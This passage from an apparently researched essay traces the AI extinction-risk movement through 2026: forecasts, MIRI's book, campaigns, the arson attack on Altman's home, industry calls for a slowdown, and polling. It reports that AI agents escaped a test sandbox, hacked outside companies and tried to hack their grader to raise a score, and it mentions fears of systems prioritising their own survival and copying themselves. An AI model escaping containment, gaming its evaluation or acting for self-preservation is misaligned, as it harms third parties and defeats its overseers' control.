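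On 9 July 2026 the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommendations for governments. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* summarises the plan as a "verified slowdown", agreed by the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and share everything about their work except the models themselves, so that outsiders could check it. In theory this openness would also reduce the pressure to race, since neither country would have to guess what the other was hiding.

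*AI 2027* portrayed governments realistically and needed some luck with alignment to end well. *Plan A* reverses this by assuming sensible governments and then exploring how the technical work would go, a contrast Lifland agreed with when his interviewer suggested it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably wouldn't listen. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

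On 10 November the project's forecasts returned to 2027. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

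All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause and thought AI might be able to take over within six to twelve months. His round-up also has a section on sceptics.

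The new forecast rests on better evidence than the old one because it starts from what AI already does inside a company. But its methods are less independent than they look, since most of them extrapolate from recent figures about a single company, Anthropic. One method keeps the project's earlier model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's estimate. The model had assigned a very low probability to the futures that do match, so only its most extreme results remain, and the authors say they don't yet know where the model went wrong. Titotal's objections to the 2025 calculation concern its method, so they would still hold if the predicted date proved correct.

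### Why MIRI turned to the public

MIRI cut back its public outreach in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. In 2022 Yudkowsky declared the research a failure, and in a post on 1 April he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because, he said, humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as only ostensibly an April Fool's joke.

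In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, so they thought the best remaining hope was for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The reaction to the 2023 letters and articles had also convinced them that outsiders would listen.

MIRI also stood out from better-connected rivals for its blunt message. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls that when he was giving out grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of a group with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton. MIRI answered "moral clarity". By contrast, most people in AI safety, including Alexander, were uncertain and confused.

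### The book's argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think the default result of building superhuman AI is losing control of it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers and find out what goals the model has. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers grow an AI rather than build it.

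*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution to show how training can produce goals that nobody intended. Evolution favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution rewarded could hardly have predicted this. In the same way, an AI that learned to be helpful might end up with goals that have little to do with people.

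As in his *TIME* article, Yudkowsky expects a much cleverer AI of this kind to take what people need to live. He and Soares can't say exactly how it would win, just as nobody can predict the moves a top chess program will use to beat them. The middle of the book illustrates one way it could happen with the story of a fictional AI called Sable.

Yudkowsky still expects no second chance after a failure, and the book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back to repair. He and Soares therefore want an international ban strict enough to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision.

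The step about goals is probably the most important. It is easier to believe that training gives an AI some strange goals than to be sure that those goals would leave no room for people. Lifland's doubts about the ending of *AI 2027* apply here too, since he accepts nearly every earlier step and still thinks universal death less likely than not. General readers therefore heard from two groups in the same small community, one of which was certain of an outcome that the other considered about as likely as not.

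### Sales and reviews

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the *New York Times* bestseller list, which ranks books without giving the number of copies sold. Its endorsements were meant to impress people outside the field. On the book's website, Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, calls its case compelling, and the actor Mark Ruffalo compares the book to a fire alarm.

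The trade press mostly liked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the encyclopedia article on the book, Kirkus called it timely and terrifying, and Booklist gave it a starred review. Publishers Weekly thought the warning deserved attention but found some of the parables weak and said the book included very few opposing views.

Reviewers who already knew the subject were divided. A *Book Review* on LessWrong agreed with the title if "probably" is added before "dies", and considered the book the best long explanation of the case. Another critic joked about publishing a rebuttal that would give low odds of anyone dying but still recommend serious global cooperation. Collier's *More Was Possible*, in *Asterisk*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but much less coherent, with unexplained premises and examples that didn't quite make sense. In Transformer's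 *Book Review*, the reviewer wanted the book to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read.

Almost all the detailed reviews came from people outside the book's intended audience. Clara Collier says this of herself, and adds that she can't guess whether newcomers will find the book convincing. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* comes closest to showing how a newcomer might respond. Its writer had read popular books on AI but had never found a simple version of Yudkowsky's case, which is scattered across more than a million words online. This book mostly provided one. That suggests it can explain the argument to an interested reader, but the review doesn't show how many people with no previous interest bought or finished it.

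### Politicians and a film

Senator Bernie Sanders was the most prominent politician to seek out Yudkowsky and Soares. He met them at MIRI's offices in Berkeley in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In December 2025 he had already called for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because he feared that AI would enrich billionaires and destroy jobs. The meeting may have added the risk of extinction to his reasons.

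The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, five weeks after the book. The institute had been campaigning for years and had probably begun collecting signatures before the book appeared. Hinton and Bengio signed alongside Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, which is evidence of how widely interest in the subject had spread. The statement's demand is milder than the book's because it includes conditions for lifting the ban.

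ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, takes the argument to legislators in private briefings. In May 2025 it reported that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. By December more than 100 had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This public support is better evidence of the campaign's influence than the number of briefings, because politicians who let a campaign publish their names accept some responsibility for its message. But some of them may have agreed before anyone briefed them, and signing is much less politically risky than voting against the government.

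The documentary *The AI Doc* opened at the Sundance film festival in January 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks what sort of world his child will live in. He puts the question to people who fear extinction, people who expect AI to bring enormous benefits, and the heads of AI companies. The film's subtitle, *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, hints at his conclusion. Viewers could leave more worried or less, so ticket sales would not measure how well the film spread the warning about extinction.

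### Ordinary supporters and the attack on Altman's home

A bestselling book and a senator's involvement did not produce a mass movement. In March 2026 Soares spoke at Stop the AI Race, a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some with signs that few passers-by would have understood.

Transformer's article argues that the movement needs "normies", people with no connection to the forums or laboratories. It cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First wants campaigners to start with jobs, surveillance, children and data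 centres, and to present extinction as another result of letting a few billionaires do as they like.

John Sherman, a former television producer from Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. He now runs a non-profit that explains the risk to people without technical backgrounds. He is a rare named example of an outsider who can identify the text that got him involved.

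The policy commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement. He thinks the safety community's main strengths are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. He also expects that a coalition covering every concern about AI would eventually stop campaigning on extinction. For example, the public may support a ban on data centres, which might do little to make AI safe. McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that these will reflect the concerns of the people who take part.

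The argument became more urgent after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Earlier in the year he had written blog posts about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for firing shots at the house.

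The suspect had also reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. These writings suggest that fear of extinction was a likely motive, but they don't prove it. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Others in the safety community also quickly condemned the attack. Many people outside that community made jokes online or offered to pay the suspect's bail.

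The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the laboratories shut. The center said such statements didn't reflect its values.

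A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it. Yudkowsky's answer in 2023 was that he wanted only lawful force by governments. A practical answer is that burning one executive's house would not stop the other companies and would make the movement's warnings easier to dismiss. These answers may not reach an angry 20-year-old, so campaigners have reason to state them often, alongside the warning.

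Transformer suggests that political organising would give angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have not led to much violence against oil executives. The suspect's history doesn't fit this comparison very well, because he had already found a peaceful campaign group, PauseAI, and had been posting in its chat for about two years. A single attack isn't enough to show whether PauseAI was too small to offer him much to do, as the article's argument would imply, or whether no organisation would have made a difference.

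## The public warnings of September 2026

Less than two months after the attack on Altman's house, Anthropic said the world might need a way to pause AI development. By mid-September, hundreds of employees at rival companies and the heads of four leading laboratories had made related demands, and existential risk had become one of the biggest stories in American news. Writers on LessWrong had made most of the arguments years earlier, so the arguments alone do not explain the sudden attention.

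### A report and a break-in

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, that AI systems might soon design their own successors. By May, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it merged. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark admitted that counting lines almost certainly exaggerated the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. If AI took over that job too, they wrote, faults rare in today's models might become more common with each new generation "until we lose control of them".

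Favaro and Clark wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause", but they did not ask anyone to stop. They expected Anthropic to use that option only if other leading developers did the same and everyone could check that they had. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. They would also need a way to detect cheating, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Readers of the news could easily have missed these conditions. In the opening paragraph of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

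Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that some critics doubted the company's forecast. By contrast, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, argued that Anthropic was right to issue a warning but had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology. The article describes future systems that might put their own survival first and copy themselves to computers around the world. It stated these fears directly, whereas CSIS's scholars had usually translated them into more familiar terms.

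The danger became easier to picture on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

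### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would include technical ways to check what other companies and countries were doing, and institutions to act on the results. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

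akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. By early September there were more than 1,300. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count of signatures by company from the first evening:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
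| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

About 4% of the three companies' staff had signed, half of them at Anthropic. The share was much higher among senior staff. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Few people at these companies had signed the 2023 pause letter, which asked their employers to stop work. The new letter asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen, so employees could sign it without criticising their company.

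Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Their involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of what workers would say against their managers' wishes, but better evidence of what the companies were prepared to support in public.

LessWrong's circle disagreed about the statement's wording. Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, thought the statement went about as far as it could without losing important signatures, and that its vagueness about existential risk was deliberate and wise. Soares called it "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, in which the signatories said that a better future was possible but "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a statement by praising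 the commute.

Soares also picked out the phrase "emerging risks". The public might take it to mean agents that break into other companies, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. The Future of Life Institute's letters of 2015 and 2023 had gained support through the same kind of ambiguity and left the same doubt about what the signatures meant.

### Coxon's resignation

On the evening of 8 September, the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on X: "I resigned from Anthropic today. Neither company is acting responsibly." The other company was OpenAI, his previous employer. According to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), he had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its knowledge and abilities. He insisted that he was not repeating a marketing line, and that AI developers sincerely thought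 the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030.

He accused OpenAI's staff of failing to absorb how much was at stake, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to be as careful.

Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Sam Marks, who had debated with Ngo whether safety research had done more harm than good, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

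Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But readers who had never heard of the survey could now see a manager at a leading AI company give such a number under his own name.

By the following evening, X had recorded more than 115 million views of Coxon's post, over five times LessWrong's page views for the whole of 2025. Although X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, while a LessWrong page view requires someone to open the page, the difference in reach is still very large.

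Coxon was more measured when he spoke to a reporter. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in future. He also thought that people at the laboratories sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China to justify continuing. Far fewer people would have seen these remarks than the accusation that both companies were acting irresponsibly.

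### The call for a slowdown

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents sacrificed individual members for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That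 would be a much smaller catastrophe than the extinction Coxon had written about.

The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They might need the government's help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
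3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, in particular China.

Amodei did not propose halting training, and he thought Western companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He argued that nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023, because models could not yet act on their own or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them then would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria, whereas the models of 2026 offered plenty to study. This is a fair point about laboratory research but a less convincing one about law and diplomacy, because Anthropic itself had complained in its June report that systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and governments could have started on one in 2023.

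### Why an insider's post spread

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that Coxon's resignation had brought the safety debate to the wider public that week. The obvious explanation is Coxon's credibility, since he had helped to build the systems he was warning about and left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, but a post accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to raise their value.

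Credibility can't be the whole explanation. Hinton was far more eminent than Coxon when he left Google in 2023, and Kokotajlo had quarrelled publicly with OpenAI in 2024. Pachocki, a chief scientist, had said something similar days before Coxon. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted him on 6 September as believing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Readers outside the industry might not have realised that this was alarming, whereas Coxon said that people could die and had just resigned over it. Within hours, reporters could also cite two of his former colleagues, who confirmed that he was describing what people at Anthropic believed.

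A forum post rarely has these advantages, and LessWrong's readers expect a writer to know the earlier discussion. Coxon, by contrast, wrote seven paragraphs that assumed no prior knowledge.

The incidents of that summer probably mattered as much as the speaker. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as a reason he changed his mind, and Marks cited the same kind of incident in support of Coxon. On 3 September, before Coxon had written anything, the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety described the hacking and deception by AI agents as "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). This is good evidence that the incidents influenced insiders and some politicians. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack seven weeks before Coxon resigned, without a comparable public reaction.

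A third possibility is that many people already believed AI could cause human extinction, and Coxon gave them a reason to think about it that week. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. By August, about a third of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction.

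The political timing also helped. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centres were already unpopular, and some members of Congress were pleading with Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

These explanations are largely compatible. Many people already believed that AI could be dangerous, the incidents gave evidence that AI systems could escape control, and the resignation turned both into a story about a person. Forums may have helped form those beliefs, particularly among the insiders, but the polls can't separate their influence from that of films, ChatGPT or the news.

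### What the polls found

Public First, a polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. Quinnipiac University published a national poll on 30 September, and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed on 8 October.

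| Poll | What people judged | Main result | Stronger answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate | 37% "significant" or "almost certain" |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast" | |

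Several news outlets rounded the *Politico* result up to two thirds, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave the exact figure. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The word "terrified" goes beyond the poll, which asked how large people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it.

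Quinnipiac's headline figure was ten points higher, probably in large part because its poll did ask about feelings. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction might, without contradicting themselves, tell one pollster that the risk is very small and another that they are somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also used milder wording. It is easier to agree that AI could "potentially threaten" human survival than that it could destroy humanity. The strongest answers were almost equally common in the two polls, which suggests that the gap comes mostly from people with moderate views. The two weeks between the polls could also account for some of the gap.

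Neither result shows that fear had risen since *The Argument*'s poll in June. That poll asked whether extinction was likely, and people can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The summer's incidents and the September warnings had evidently not changed people's general opinion of AI much.

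The polls also differed on support for a pause because they offered different choices. When *Politico* asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% wanted to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some of the people who chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

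Trump's voters were only slightly less worried than Kamala Harris's, even though Trump had been playing down the danger. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The two groups differed more over a pause, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters favoured.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. On this point the public agreed with CSIS's scholars, who had long paid more attention to misuse, rather than with LessWrong.

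### Did the alarm serve the companies?

Critics immediately voiced the same suspicion that had followed the 2023 extinction statement. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the warnings were "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

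The companies had a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own share sale. Berkowitz suggested that promising restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules imposed by others, such as the ban on the most advanced AI that Bernie Sanders wanted. Amodei said that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This might win over reluctant competitors, but his critics feared an agreement among the leading companies that preserved their positions. Musk also had a financial interest in his support, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres.

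The charge is less convincing against Coxon, who gave up his shares, or against Hubinger, who said that his own employer had no plan for its most important problem. Few companies would choose to tell investors that shortly before a share sale. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Because a delay is expensive, it is better evidence of sincerity than a signature, although Nolan had already reported that OpenAI's timetable was slipping towards 2027.

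Both companies had taken steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. This explains why people might want outsiders to enforce the companies' promises. It doesn't prove that the warnings were false, because a company that sincerely fears a race may keep racing, as Coxon said of Anthropic.

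Most of the public seems to have drawn that distinction. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders meant their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### What followed by December

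Trump at first rejected the call to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him as blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. He also argued that China would gain if America held back. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place.

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration was using "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November, so the title does not reflect LessWrong's narrower use of the term. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by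 the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Outside auditors come closest to the first of Amodei's three steps, though a visiting auditor is not the same as an evaluator with an employee's access. The point of the September appeal was to limit how fast companies may develop AI, and none of the measures Reuters described does that. The September warnings may have hastened the accord, but the administration had already asked in June, after Anthropic's Mythos, to see powerful models before their release, and the attack on Hugging Face gave it another reason to act.

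In November, Amodei asked for more in a second part of his essay. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too.

Public concern outlasted the first week of headlines. A month after Coxon's post, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down. A truck driver in Minnesota told them he worried most about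 losing his job to self-driving trucks. Many of those who told pollsters in October that AI was moving too fast may likewise have been worried about something other than extinction.

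## Surveys and experiments on awareness campaigns

The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this confusion by asking people to name three possible causes of human extinction, in a question that doesn't mention AI. The share of Americans who name AI has risen in every survey since December 2022. The surveys can't show what caused the rise, so researchers have also run experiments that compare people who saw a warning about AI with people who didn't.

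### The Observatory's five surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results so far, each from a survey of 300 adults in the United States:

| Survey | Named AI | Number of people | Change since previous survey, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 21 | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 36 | +5 (± 4.7) |
| April 2024 | 15% | 45 | +3 (± 5.5) |
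| December 2025 | 24% | 72 | +9 (± 6.3) |
| August 2026 | 34% | 102 | +10 (± 7.2) |

The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error, from the standard formula for comparing two random samples. For the rise from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, the formula gives

1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.056,

so awareness rose by 17 points in those three years, give or take about 6. Over all five surveys the rise was 27 points, with almost the same margin. Luck in the choice of respondents could hardly explain rises that large.

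Sampling error could easily explain the rise from 12% to 15%. Yet the year between those two surveys included the extinction statement, Altman's appearance before the Senate and the summit at Bletchley Park. If the warnings of 2023 led many Americans to think of AI as a cause of extinction, either most of them already did by April, or they had forgotten a year later, or they were too few for a survey of 300 people to detect. A larger survey could have narrowed down these possibilities. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) reports on a survey of about 5,600 Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities. With samples of that size, the margin of error on a change from 12% to 15% would be about 1.3 points.

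The Observatory also thinks awareness is rising faster than before, though it calls this conclusion speculative. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. But the difference between those rates is 0.8 points a month with a margin of error of 1.1, so it may be due to chance. Both rates also depend on the December 2025 survey. If that survey's figure was too low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast.

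### What an online panel adds to the uncertainty

These margins apply to random samples of the whole population, but the Observatory recruited its respondents on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Prolific users may think about technology more than most people do. If the panel overstated awareness by five points in every survey, the measured change would still be correct, but it would be wrong if awareness changed by a different amount among panel members than in the whole population.

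In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If Prolific's members took up AI faster than other Americans, their awareness probably rose faster too. Some members may also paste the Observatory's question into a chatbot, which would very likely list AI. Otto admits that some participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers contradict each other. He doesn't consider the percentage very meaningful by itself, but he trusts the upward trend.

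Even a panel recruited at random needs some weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania gives some of its panelists' answers more weight than others so that the sample matches the population, which raises the margin of error for 1,320 people from 2.7 points to 3.5. If the Observatory had to weight its sample as heavily, the margin of error on the 17-point rise would be about 7 points instead of 6, and the rise would still be far too large to be due to chance.

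A YouGov poll that asked a different kind of question casts more doubt on the rise. In August 2025 YouGov showed 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. Only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with about 17% in 2023, while 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. The Observatory's figure doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, but YouGov's had barely changed by August 2025, even though including AI in a list should make it easier to think of. Most of the Observatory's rise may have come in the last four months of 2025, when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was on sale, or Prolific's members may have changed while the rest of the country didn't, but the two surveys can't show which happened.

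Both questions are flawed because they allow people only three answers. In YouGov's survey, 56% of Democrats chose climate change and 12% chose AI, compared with 12% and 18% of Republicans. But a Democrat could fear AI more than a Republican does and still leave it out of their three answers. A reader of Otto's post similarly objected that rankings reveal little about how large people think a risk is. Otto replied that the Observatory had also asked for probabilities, but that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk. He said the two methods usually showed similar trends.

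### YouGov's question about concern

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. These polls measure prompted concern, and their results over time look quite different from the Observatory's.

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 people on 3 April 2023 and found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. The total fell to 43% that November, according to YouGov, and to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) found that it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

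Concern fell by ten points in the year and a half after the pause letter, well beyond the margin of error. The rise in the spring of 2025 was barely statistically significant. The total for June 2025 was almost exactly what Monmouth University had found in 2015 with a slightly different question, so the forum essays, bestselling books, open letters and summits of the intervening decade had no visible effect on this measure.

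Spontaneous awareness can rise while prompted concern falls. The April 2023 poll came less than two weeks after the pause letter, when alarming stories about AI were in the news. People may worry less once the stories stop but still name AI as a possible cause when asked about extinction.

The average also hides a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

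This gap between the parties seems to have opened recently. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason and make decisions, found that political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its measure combined many worries, including inequality and the suffering of AI systems, so it could have masked a split over extinction. Early in 2026, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* showed a nine-point gap between the parties on whether "a technology" would end humanity.

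A campaign that explained how AI systems acquire the wrong goals would give liberals and conservatives the same reasons to worry. If only liberals became more worried, party politics is probably part of the explanation. Trump had played down the danger and wanted AI companies to build quickly, while Bernie Sanders had attacked those companies. Campaigners may also have reached more liberals than conservatives. Either way, YouGov's figures are poor evidence that warnings about extinction have persuaded Americans in general.

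### How wording changes the answer

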